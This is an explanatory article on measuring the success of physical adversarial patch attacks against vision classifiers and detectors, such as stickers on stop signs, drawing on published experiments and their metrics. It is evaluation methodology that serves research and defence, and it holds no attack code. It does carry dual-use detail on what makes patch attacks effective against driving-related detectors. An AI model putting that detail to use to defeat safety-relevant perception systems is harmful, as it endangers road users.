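# Measuring the success of physical adversarial attacks: video frames, whole runs and the gap between simulation and reality

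## What a physical attack test measures

A physical adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI vision system err by changing something its camera sees, without access to the camera's data or the software behind it. The attacker usually uses a patch, a printed or displayed pattern placed in the scene, for example on a road sign or a shirt. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 150 papers on such attacks and listed the attack success rate as one of two popular measures of their effect. For video, that rate is normally the percentage of frames in which the attack fooled the model. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) called this percentage the consistent measure for physical attacks.

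A frame-level success rate of 85 percent means that the model made the intended error in 85 of every 100 frames that the testers counted. To judge whether a car would have driven past the stop sign, readers also need to know how the testers got from a pattern on a computer to that percentage.

### What the model outputs

A classifier takes one picture and returns one label, usually with a probability for every label it has learned. It doesn't give a location, so a road-sign classifier needs a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector takes the whole scene and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score.

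*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a common detector, produces its list of detected objects. The software divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells, and the network predicts five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidates per frame. Each candidate has a box confidence (the probability that it contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the box confidence by the highest of these probabilities and discards the box if the product is below a set confidence threshold. Finally, it removes boxes that largely overlap with others.

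The same frame can count as a success or a failure for the attack, depending on the detector's threshold. Suppose the best box around a stop sign has a box confidence of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.4, so that the product is 0.24. At YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, the detector reports nothing. At 0.1, the value Eykholt and colleagues set in their experiments, it reports a stop sign. Their copy of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first picks out regions worth labeling and then classifies each one, had a default threshold of 0.8. Testers sometimes have good reasons to change these settings. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, raised a face detector's threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because it detected faces too readily, but this change also makes a face easier to hide.

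### Three goals for an attack

A hiding attack is meant to stop a detector from reporting an object that is there, and an appearing attack is meant to make it report one that is not. These names come from work such as *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018); Eykholt's group called them disappearance and creation attacks. A misclassification attack leaves the object in view but makes the model mislabel it, and is the only one of the three that makes sense against a plain classifier.

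With a detector, the distinction between hiding an object and having it mislabelled is less clear. In digital tests by Lu and colleagues, the detector sometimes missed an altered stop sign altogether and sometimes reported a kite in its place. A tester who counts every frame without a "stop sign" box will score both results as hiding.

Misclassification attacks can be targeted, where the attacker chooses which wrong label the classifier should give, or untargeted, where any wrong label counts. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it a cash machine. The classifier gave that label in 10 of 14 photographs taken from different positions, a targeted success rate of 71.4 percent. It mislabelled the mug in all 14, so the untargeted success rate was 100 percent.

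The attack's goal also determines whether a model's ordinary mistakes raise or lower the score. If a detector often misses small or badly lit objects, those misses count as successes for a hiding attack. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed a green vase with no patch in the scene, and at the closest distance, under an LED bulb, the detector found it in none of 500 frames. A hiding patch with no effect would have scored 100 percent under those conditions. The remedy is to film the same test with the unaltered object as a clean control.

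### One test from pattern to percentage

The 2018 stop-sign test by Eykholt and colleagues followed the usual steps, starting with a computer search for colors that would lower the detector's stop-sign score across many pictures. The choice of pictures limits the result. The group's early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the later search had to include signs in random positions and rotations.

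The next step is printing, where a pattern can lose most of its effect. Printers cannot reproduce every color, and cameras blur or shift the printed ones. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a detector found a stop sign with one digitally added pattern in 1 of 110 frames. When they printed that pattern, stuck it to a real sign and filmed it, the detector found the sign in 121 of 185 frames. It found a smaller, unaltered sign nearby in 109 of 187 frames, a slightly lower share.

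Eykholt's group applied its pattern either as a poster over the whole sign or as two rectangular stickers. The group then filmed for several seconds, from 30 feet away until the sign was entirely out of view. The placement affected the results, because the detector began to find the stickered sign again when part of it had left the frame.

When an attack is filmed, its result also depends on light, distance, angle, background and the camera. Changing the bulb alone can reverse the result. In one setup tested by Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero, the vase was five inches behind the surface that held the patch. The detector found the vase in 20 of 500 frames under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under an LED bulb, with the same patch in the same place.

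The frames then go to the model, often after cropping or resizing. In their classifier study, Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand, and the sticker attack on a stop sign made one classifier output the target label in 100 percent of stationary images and another in 80 percent. With partly random crops, the averages were 70 and 60 percent.

Finally the testers mark each frame as a success or a failure and take an average. The 2018 detector test produced these shares of frames without a stop-sign detection:

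| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 202/236 (85.6%) | 156/215 (72.5%) | 210/247 (85.0%) | 146/230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 189/220 (85.9%) | 84/209 (40.2%) | 146/248 (58.9%) | 47/249 (18.9%) |

The group computed the patterns against YOLO v2, so a weaker effect on Faster R-CNN is expected. The frame totals differ between the two rows even though the videos were the same. The results also include no count for an unaltered sign, so it is unclear how many of the misses the detectors would have made anyway.

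### Why video complicates the score

A car that approaches a sign from 250 feet at 20 miles per hour, with a camera recording 30 frames a second, captures about 255 frames in eight and a half seconds. The car moves about a foot between frames, so neighboring frames are nearly identical. Half of the frames come from beyond 125 feet, where the sign is small and a detector may miss it with or without a patch. Only about 30 come from the last 30 feet, the whole range that the 2018 test covered, so an average over all 255 frames mostly reflects results for distant signs.

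Nearly identical frames also add less evidence than their number suggests. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero kept the camera, patch and vase still and took 500 frames of each arrangement. Their results cover 80 combinations of patch, position, distance and light, counting a plain white square as a patch. In 53 of these, the vase was detected in either all 500 frames or none, so a single frame would have given the same result.

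A vehicle acts on the sequence of frames. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that fooling one frame or a few is not enough against a detector on a moving car, because the distance and angle keep changing. The order of the errors matters as well as their number. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described a video in which YOLO detected the stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake safely. If the same number of detections had come at the start of the approach, the car would have had ample time to stop, but the frame-level success rate would have been the same.

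Testers can claim success at four levels:

- **Frame:** the model made the intended error on a single image.
- **Clip:** the attack met some stated standard over one continuous recording, such as an error in most of its frames. A clip may cover only part of an approach.
- **Run:** the attack achieved its goal in one complete trial, such as one drive past the sign.
- **System:** the whole product displayed or did the wrong thing, after any tracking, voting or memory between the model and the driver's screen or the brakes.

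An attack can score high at one level of measurement and zero at the next. Suppose a detector is tested on ten runs of 200 frames each and misses the sign in 1,800 of the 2,000 frames, which gives the attack a frame-level success rate of 90 percent. If all 200 detections fall in one run, the sign stays hidden throughout the other nine. If they are spread evenly, 20 to a run, the detector finds the sign in every run, and the attack never succeeds under a rule that requires the sign to stay hidden throughout.

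The right rule depends on the system. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) assumed that a real vehicle would follow the majority of predictions, and they left open whether their attack would defeat a full control pipeline. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. Against such a system, a hiding attack must work at every moment when the sign could be detected, while an appearing attack needs to work at only one.

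### The 2017 dispute over distance and angle

Researchers argued about much of this in the second half of 2017. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that altered stop signs no longer fooled detectors when the camera moved. They printed the signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. With one attack method, YOLO detected the altered signs 45 percent as often as the unaltered ones at 0.5 meters and 96 percent as often at 1.5 meters. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it, recording two frames a second. In one case, the detector labeled the sign a sports ball in two frames and labeled it correctly in the others. They argued that a car taking a rolling majority vote over its frames would still recognize the sign.

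The experiment supported a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. At 1.5 meters YOLO found only 28 percent of the unaltered printed signs, so the attack had few detections left to prevent, and the 96 percent figure is the ratio of 27 to 28. Lu's group also conceded that its attack was directed in large part at detector outputs unrelated to stop signs.

OpenAI replied within days. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) granted that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. He then computed pictures to fool the classifier under many random changes of scale, rotation and position at once, and these kept fooling it. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) presented the approach in full in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. A later version of that paper, also from 2017, added a 3D-printed turtle. Every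 frame of a video of the turtle was passed through a classifier, which consistently labeled it a rifle.

The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt's group were also tested on a classifier, and produced the chosen wrong label in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a moving car. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the group's videos through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought cropping probably explained the difference. A close crop, resized to a standard shape, removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier, whereas a detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not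 that detectors were immune.

By December both groups had done so. Lu and colleagues got printed signs past Faster R-CNN in some circumstances, though only the most heavily altered of their three patterns worked at all well. The Eykholt group's note reported stickers that fooled YOLO. These results showed that such objects could exist, but not how often they work. The two groups had also been measuring different things, since one had been scoring a classifier on hand-cropped frames and the other a detector on whole scenes.

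Eykholt and colleagues wrote in their classifier paper that they knew of no standardized method for evaluating physical attacks, and proposed one with a laboratory stage and a drive-by stage. In November 2025, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues still described physical evaluation as "often conducted unsystematically" in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, and wrote that the success rates over video frames used in earlier studies do not allow a fair comparison between patches.

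## Deciding what counts as a success, and out of how many frames

To calculate an attack's success rate, testers have to decide which model outputs count as a success and which frames belong in the total. Published studies differ on both, and these choices can change the rate for the same set of recordings by tens of percentage points.

### The raw share of frames

The simplest rate is the number of frames in which the attack worked, divided by the number of frames filmed. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) used this rate to test patches shown on screens attached to the sides and back of a car. The researchers filmed the car in an underground parking lot, moving the camera around it at a distance of four meters, and ran YOLO v2 on the video with a confidence threshold of 0.5. They counted a frame as a success if the detector did not report the car as a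 car.

This formula has no term for how often the detector finds the car without the patches, so it measures the attack's effect only if the detector would otherwise have found the car in every frame. That may be close to true at four meters in a parking lot, but it is false for a long approach to a road sign, which starts at a distance where the detector cannot find any sign, altered or not.

### Counting only what the model gets right without the attack

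Eykholt and colleagues built the clean control into the formula for their classifier tests. They photographed the clean and the altered sign from the same distances and angles, and counted a pair of pictures only if the model had labeled the clean one correctly:

conditional rate = (pairs with the clean picture labeled correctly and the altered picture given the target label) ÷ (pairs with the clean picture labeled correctly)

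For an untargeted attack, any wrong label on the altered picture counts as a success. The condition keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the score.

The formula goes by several names. The survey by Wei and colleagues defines the attack success rate in much the same way, with a total that includes only objects the model recognized without an attack. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on radar images, calls the untargeted version the fooling rate. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "attack success rate" whether the total includes every frame.

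Suppose testers photograph a sign from 100 positions, with and without a patch. The detector finds the clean sign from 70 of them. With the patch on, it misses the sign from 42 of those 70 positions and from 27 of the other 30. The raw success rate is 69 percent, while the rate conditional on the detector finding the clean sign is 42 out of 70, or 60 percent.

The formula ignores the three positions from which the detector found the patched sign but not the clean one, so a patch's score does not fall when it sometimes helps the detector. The total can also be small and differ between models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) used a conditional rate to compare eleven models on 999 street pictures. Only 305 of the pictures qualified for InternVL3-2B. Its score covers the pictures that were easy for it, while a better model's score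 also covers many harder ones.

A less obvious problem arises when the model's output changes from frame to frame. Suppose a detector finds a distant sign in a random 70 percent of frames, and a patch has no effect. Among the pairs in which the detector found the clean sign, it will still miss the patched one 30 percent of the time, so the patch gets a conditional rate of 30 percent. Digital tests avoid this because a detector normally gives the same output for the same stored picture, but two exposures by a real camera are never quite the same. In one of the motionless arrangements that Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed, the detector found the bare vase in only 404 of 500 frames.

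### Why two drives do not produce pairs

With a fixed camera, testers can photograph the clean sign, attach the stickers and photograph it again from the same spot, but they can't do this from a moving car. For their drive-by tests, Eykholt and colleagues recorded one set of videos with a clean sign and another with an altered one. They took every tenth frame and wrote that they applied a "similar formula" to the sampled frames.

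The frames of two drives do not line up, because the car's speed varied between 0 and 20 miles per hour. If a car starts 250 feet from the sign and holds 20 miles per hour, it is about 103 feet away after five seconds. At 15 miles per hour it is still 140 feet away. The same frame number therefore shows a larger sign in the video of the faster drive, and the car's position in its lane, the sunlight and the camera's focus may also differ. The mismatch did not affect the result for the classifier LISA-CNN, which labeled the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. Every frame of the attacked drive therefore qualifies, and the conditional rate equals the raw rate.

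When the model makes mistakes on the clean sign, testers have to fall back on distance bins. They sort the frames of both drives by distance, for example into five-meter ranges, and compare the clean and attacked detection rates in each bin. This is only approximate, because testers cannot tell from the two rates which attacked frames the model would have gotten right without the attack.

The share of clean frames with a detection, *c*, and the share of attacked frames with a miss, *m*, set limits on the conditional rate. If the frames could be paired, the share of pairs with both a clean detection and an attacked miss would be at most the smaller of *c* and *m*, and at least the larger of *c* + *m* − 1 and zero. Dividing these limits by *c* gives the range for the conditional rate. If the detector always finds the clean sign in a bin, *c* is 1 and both limits equal *m*, so the conditional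 rate is *m*.

### Dividing by the number of detections

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) used yet another total for its drive-by tests, the number of frames with a detection. The success rate was the share of those frames in which the sign received the target label. A car approached printed signs from about 25 meters at 16 kilometers per hour, and the software processed one frame in five. It looked for circular shapes, cropped them and passed them to a classifier, then discarded low-confidence results as false detections. Altered traffic signs scored 92.8 percent on average, altered logos 52.5 percent and specially designed signs 96.5 percent.

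This rate measures how well the attack works on the classifier once the earlier stage has found something, not how much of the approach the attack covers. At that speed the software would process about 34 frames. If it accepted a detection in only ten of them and gave the target label in nine, the score would be 90 percent, even though the software gave that label in only about a quarter of the frames it processed.

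The confidence threshold also affects the total number of frames. If the classifier's confidence in its reading of an altered sign falls below the threshold, there is no detection, and the frame is left out of the total instead of counting as a failure. If the altered object is a real speed-limit sign, a driver-assistance system might then get no speed limit at all, which is also an error. The formula doesn't work for hiding attacks, because it leaves out the frames without a detection, which are the ones where the attack succeeds.

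### Subtracting the clean failure rate

The attack gain is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate of the clean control under the same conditions. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) calculate it separately for each range of distances and viewing angles. They use it for untargeted and hiding attacks because a model can fail in those ways from a difficult viewpoint even without a patch. Targeted attacks need the correction less, since a model seldom gives an unaltered stop sign the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

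In the example with 100 positions, the detector missed 69 patched signs and 30 clean ones, so the gain is 39 percentage points. Testers can calculate it from two miss rates measured under comparable conditions, without pairs. A patch with no effect scores about zero even if the detector flickers, and one that makes the object easier to find gets a negative score.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had proposed nearly the same measure in their 2020 paper. For each environmental condition, they subtracted the number of detections with the patch from the number without it and divided by the number of frames. They then averaged the results over 20 conditions. The maximum score is 1 if the detector finds the object in every frame without the patch, and lower if it doesn't. Their three patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135.

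That last condition is the weakness of subtraction. With the vase 15 inches behind the patch, under a halogen bulb, the best patch hid it in all 500 frames. But the detector had found the bare vase in only 298, so the patch scored 0.596. The two researchers acknowledged that a low score could reflect either a poor patch or a poor baseline. Over all 20 conditions, the detector found the bare vase in 77.7 percent of frames, so no patch could have scored above 0.777 overall. Liang and colleagues prefer the conditional rate because subtraction can understate the effect of the pattern when the control itself causes many failures.

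For filmed tests, the gain is usually the safer measure because it does not require pairs, which the testers never had. Testers can account for its low maximum by reporting the clean detection rate beside it.

They also need to count each frame at most once, however many boxes the detector draws in it. In one of Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's conditions, the detector drew two boxes on the vase in nearly every frame, one on the upper part and one on the lower. The 500 frames produced 955 detections, and the score counted them all. Counting at most one detection per frame would have raised that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

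### One published attack, scored again

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed several altered stop signs from the direction of a passing car. They mainly wanted to know whether detection errors would make a simulated car run the sign, but they also published detection rates for the altered and clean signs at each distance. One of the attacks was RP2, the method of Eykholt's group, which they rebuilt because they could not obtain the original code. Under the original outdoor conditions, their version hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 61.0 percent of frames, close to the 63.5 percent Eykholt's group reported.

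Each rate in the table below comes from at least 400 frames. The gain is the clean detection rate minus the attacked one.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | RP2 sign detected | Attack gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | −0.1 |
| 25–45 m (four bins) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

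Wang and colleagues gave the attack an overall success rate of 71.2 percent, which is the average miss rate over the nine bins. They left the corresponding entry for the clean sign blank, but it comes to 66.4 percent, so the average attack gain is only about 4.8 points. In five of the nine bins, YOLO v2 never detected the clean sign, so the attack could not raise the miss rate there. Between 10 and 20 meters, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

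The attack had an effect at close range. In the two bins where the detector always found the clean sign, it missed the altered one in an average of 25.9 percent of frames, a figure not inflated by failures to detect the clean sign. All three figures are correct averages of the same data. The choice of bins also matters, because the first is one meter long and counts as much as the others.

These data also show that, without pairing attacked and clean frames, the conditional rate can be known only within wide limits. Between 10 and 15 meters, the detector missed 23.8 percent of attacked frames and 28.7 percent of clean ones. If all the attacked misses fell on frames where the detector would also have missed the clean sign, the conditional rate would be zero. If they all fell on frames that would otherwise have been correct, it would be 33 percent. With each bin weighted equally, the limits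 for the whole approach are 17 and 35 percent.

The clean control can also change the ranking of attacks. The next table applies the same calculation to two more attacks from the study: FTE, tested on the newer detector YOLO v5, and SIB, from Zhao's group, tested on Faster R-CNN. The gains are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Attack and detector | Average miss rate, attacked | Average miss rate, clean | Attack gain, in points | Miss rate where the clean sign was always detected |
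|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 | 25.9% (2 bins) |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 14.9 | 2.3% (4 bins) |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 | 5.2% (9 bins) |

RP2 looks almost 14 times as effective as SIB by the raw rate. By attack gain, the two are about equal and FTE is far ahead of both. RP2 is first again in the last column, because nearly all of FTE's effect came from beyond 20 meters, where YOLO v5 sometimes missed the clean sign too. Much of the difference in the raw rates comes from the detectors, because YOLO v2 misses nearly every stop sign at distances where Faster R-CNN detects them all.

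### The confidence threshold

Every rate so far also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. A higher threshold raises the success rate of a hiding attack and lowers that of an appearing attack, which succeeds only if the detector's confidence in the false box stays above the threshold.

Liang and colleagues followed common practice in using a threshold of 0.5 for conventional detectors and 0.3 for detectors that search for any object the user names in text. A patch that lowers a person's score to 0.4 therefore hides the person from the first type but not the second. This choice is reasonable, but it means that a comparison between the two types partly reflects the difference in threshold. Reporting results at several thresholds avoids the problem, provided that the clean control uses the same thresholds.

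### How much of the object a box must cover

A detection also has to be in the right place. Testers measure this with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a detection usually needs 0.5 to count as correct. A box scores exactly 0.5 if it is the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width, or if it covers only the upper half of a standing person.

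Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that this requirement exaggerates the danger of hiding attacks. They show pictures in which a patch broke one good box into several small ones, or left a single box around part of a person. No box reached the required overlap of 0.5, so the usual rule counted the person as hidden. They argue that a car would still have slowed down or stopped, because the detector reported someone there. They propose counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one at all.

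Their full measure is less strict than this sounds, because it counts a whole picture as a success if the patch hides even one person in it. If the patch hides one of ten pedestrians in a picture, the success rate is 10 percent when counted by person but 100 percent when counted by picture. In a crowd, the zero-overlap rule can also miss real detector failures, because a box drawn around one pedestrian may touch the outline of a hidden neighbor.

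Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of misplaced boxes. They divide failures into omission, where the model returns no box, substitution, where it draws a box around the patch, and displacement, where the box matches neither the person nor the patch. They write that only omission is visible to the rest of the system, and that a confident box in the wrong place may be more dangerous. Their patch made Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers written requests with box coordinates, fail on 20.1 percent of the counted pictures. None of these failures was an omission, so a tester who counted only missing boxes would have reported a failure rate of zero.

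What should count as a success depends on what the system does with the box. A rough box around a pedestrian's chest may be enough for emergency braking, but a robot arm that reaches for the center of the box needs the box to be in the right place. Testers can report failures by type and let readers apply the rule that fits their system.

For appearing attacks, a looser overlap rule produces more successes. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, counts a "fooling event" when a predicted box overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10 and a confidence above 0.30. The IoU threshold is low to allow for the many small boxes that a patch can trigger. The overlap requirement also partly substitutes for a clean control, since it excludes most of the detector's correct reports of other objects in the scene.

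*Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) sets both the overlap and confidence limits at 0.5. A false box with an overlap of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.4 would count as a success under APRICOT's rule but not under this one. The 2022 paper also reports missed objects as a share of the real objects but mislabeled ones as a share of the predicted boxes, so a patch that triggers many extra boxes can lower its misclassification rate.

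### One wrong label or any wrong label

Eykholt and colleagues' attack on a coffee mug had a success rate of 71.4 percent with targeted scoring and 100 percent with untargeted scoring. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When partly random crops replaced careful hand-cropping, the targeted rate of their stop-sign stickers against their second classifier fell from 80 to 60 percent, but the untargeted rate rose from 87 to 100 percent. The random crops evidently disrupted both the attack and the classifier. The group gave no error rate for clean signs cropped in the same way, so the stickers may not account for all of the 100 percent.

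Untargeted scoring is especially weak for appearing attacks on a classifier whose only labels are road signs, because the classifier must label every picture as some sign. Sitawarin and colleagues found that their classifier labeled plain colored discs as traffic signs with high confidence, although the label changed with the angle and brightness. An untargeted rule would count these blank discs as highly successful attacks. The team scored only targeted attacks.

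For the same reason, targeted rates can look surprisingly low. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a study of a defense against patches, applied APRICOT's rule to an undefended Faster R-CNN and found a targeted success rate of 7.97 percent. The patches had been made using other models, which makes an attack harder, and a success required the exact label that each patch's designers had chosen. The defense reduced the rate to 2.17 percent, a drop of almost three quarters but less than six percentage points.

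### Measures without a yes or no for each frame

Some studies report a continuous quantity, which avoids having to decide what counts as a success. The most common is the drop in average precision, which Wei and colleagues list as a form of "accuracy decline". Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. As testers lower the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, and its mean over all object types is called mean average precision (mAP).

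Reporting the drop in mAP removes the dependence on a single threshold, although the calculation still includes an IoU requirement. The drop is hard to translate into a risk, because extra boxes reduce precision even if the detector also finds the person. In Cao and colleagues' examples, mAP falls almost to zero although no person goes completely undetected.

Other studies use the detector's confidence directly. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested patches on cars filmed from above. The researchers recorded videos with and without the patches, tracked each car through both sets, and divided its scores with the patches by its scores without them. This ratio reflects a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, which would not change a detection rate with a threshold of 0.5. But the ratio doesn't show how often the detector lost the car, because a score that alternates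 between 0.9 and 0.1 has the same mean as a constant 0.5. The study therefore also reports a detection rate at a set threshold.

Mean confidence is misleading if testers average it only over the frames with a detection. When the vase stood 15 inches behind the patch, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's best patch hid it completely in three of four arrangements. In the fourth, the detector found it in 479 of 500 frames with a mean confidence of 0.878, slightly above both figures for the bare vase at that distance. The average excluded the frames in which the patch worked because they had no confidence score, so a successful patch appeared to make the detector more certain.

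### What a blank patch adds

A clean control shows how often the model fails with nothing on the object. It can't show whether the printed pattern caused the additional failures, because any piece of paper covers part of the object. To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object, testers repeat the test with a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place.

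Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero used a two-inch square of white paper as a control. Over their 20 conditions, the detector missed the bare vase in 22 percent of frames, the vase behind the white square in 46 percent and the vase behind their best patch in 76 percent. Of those 76 points, about 22 were ordinary failures, 24 came from covering the vase and 30 came from the pattern. The division is approximate, partly because they filmed the bare vase only in the central position and used the same counts for the off-center tests. With one of their other patches, the detector missed the vase in only 36 percent of frames, fewer than with the plain paper.

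Testing with a blank patch also helps avoid scoring precise detectors unfairly. Liang and colleagues pasted a gray square over the center of each person and counted an adversarial patch only on pictures in which the model still found the person behind the gray square. The gray square affected models that draw tight boxes the most, because covering the middle of the body reduced their boxes' overlap below the required level. A raw success rate would have penalized those models for drawing tight boxes.

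The right control for an adversarial pattern can be a random pattern instead of a blank one. Lemeire and colleagues simulated metal reflectors around military vehicles in radar images, where the attack depends on how four bright spots are arranged. Their optimized arrangements fooled the main classifier in 69.1 percent of the images it had labeled correctly. Random arrangements of the same number of reflectors, still facing four different ways, fooled it in only 7.4 percent, so the bright spots alone explain little of the effect.

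Someone who only wants to know whether a car will miss a sign doesn't need to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the paper covering the sign. But the distinction matters for the claim that a pattern exploits a weakness in the model, and for any defense that looks for such patterns. The stop-sign data of Wang and colleagues include no results for a sign with plain stickers, so covering alone may account for part of the 25.9 percent miss rate at close range.

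## Filming the test

An overexposed patch or an unrealistic camera path affects every frame, and no formula can correct it afterward. Testers therefore have to choose the object, camera, camera path, lighting and number of repetitions before they record. The early model for these choices is the two-stage design that Eykholt and colleagues proposed for road-sign classifiers.

### Fixed positions, then a drive

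In the first stage, the group photographed a clean and an altered stop sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away. Five of the positions were at 5 feet, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees. The range of angles narrowed with distance, and at 25 feet and beyond they photographed the sign only from straight ahead. In the second stage, the group mounted a smartphone on a car and began recording about 250 feet from the sign. They drove toward it on a straight track at 0 to 20 miles per hour and stopped recording once they passed it.

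Photographs taken from fixed positions show at which distance or angle an attack fails, because little else changes between them. Filming during a drive adds vibration, blur and all the positions in between, which makes it harder to tell which of these made the attack fail in a given frame.

A printed poster over the whole stop sign made LISA-CNN, a classifier of US road signs, output the target label, Speed Limit 45, in 100 percent of the drive-by frames. Stickers on a real sign did so in 84.8 percent. These figures come from few recordings. The group took one photograph per attack at each fixed position, and the clean control for the drive was two consecutive videos. They used one straight track and did not control the light. Some of the successes were also narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the target label a confidence of 0.37 and the correct label 0.31, so a change in the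 light might have altered the result.

Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, reused the design with more photographs. They put stickers on a 30-inch stop sign and took five pictures from each of 14 positions in the earlier grid. They repeated this outdoors, indoors with the lights on and indoors with the lights off, for a total of 210 pictures per attack. They also photographed the clean sign from the same positions, and the classifier recognized it in at least 95.7 percent of the pictures under each lighting condition. For the second stage, they drove toward the sign in a private lot and scored every tenth frame.

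| Attack and classifier | Fixed positions | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt, poster, LISA-CNN | 15/15 (100%) | 100% |
| Eykholt, stickers, LISA-CNN | 15/15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Eykholt, stickers, GTSRB-CNN | 12/15 (80%) | 87.5% |
| Feng, "speed limit 30" stickers, GTSRB-Net | 201/210 (95.7%) | 39/40 (97.5%) |
| Feng, "pedestrians" stickers, GTSRB-Net | 198/210 (94.3%) | 32/39 (82.1%) |

The "pedestrians" stickers worked in every outdoor picture but in only 85.7 percent of those taken under indoor lights. The drive-by figures need more caution. A detector cropped most frames to the sign, but Feng and colleagues cropped some of the distant ones by hand because the detector could not find the sign. A car with the same detector would have sent nothing to its classifier at those moments. They also reported a clean control for the fixed positions but not for the drives.

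### The object and its mounting

The safest choice is to film the real object at full size, mounted where it would normally be. A real road sign has a reflective surface that paper lacks, and it usually stands higher than the camera. Posters are cheaper and easier to swap. For their roadside tests, Wang and colleagues printed each altered stop sign on several large sheets and joined them to make a full-size sign. If the seams or corners of such a sign lift, the footage shows dark lines or shadows across the pattern, often in some runs and not in others.

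Glare, another common fault, appears as a white area that moves across the pattern as the camera moves. Matte materials reduce it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, a 2026 study of vehicle camouflage, used a matte film for this kind of test.

Full-size outdoor tests include difficulties that testers might not think to imitate. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a desert property, mostly from 400 feet up. The 22 videos include bright reflections from the sun, dust kicked up by the Jeep and trees that partly hid it. A test with a clean model car on a table would have removed most of these difficulties. The researchers called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective."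 Dust and glare don't fully explain this result, since the detectors were also not well matched to the site and the researchers judged some of the results by eye.

### What scale models distort

Few laboratories can wrap a full-size car in a dozen patterns, so many use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models of an Audi, and the 2026 study with matte film used a 1:18 model. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) used 1:12 models, which made it practical to compare six patterns using 576 photographs of each, taken in sunlight, shadow and darkness.

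A scale model can reproduce the geometry of a real scene exactly. A 1:24 car half a meter from the lens has the same outline in the picture as a real car 12 meters away, if the camera's height is also scaled. To match a camera 1.2 meters above the road, the camera filming the model has to sit 5 centimeters above the table. If it sits higher, the footage shows too much of the car's roof.

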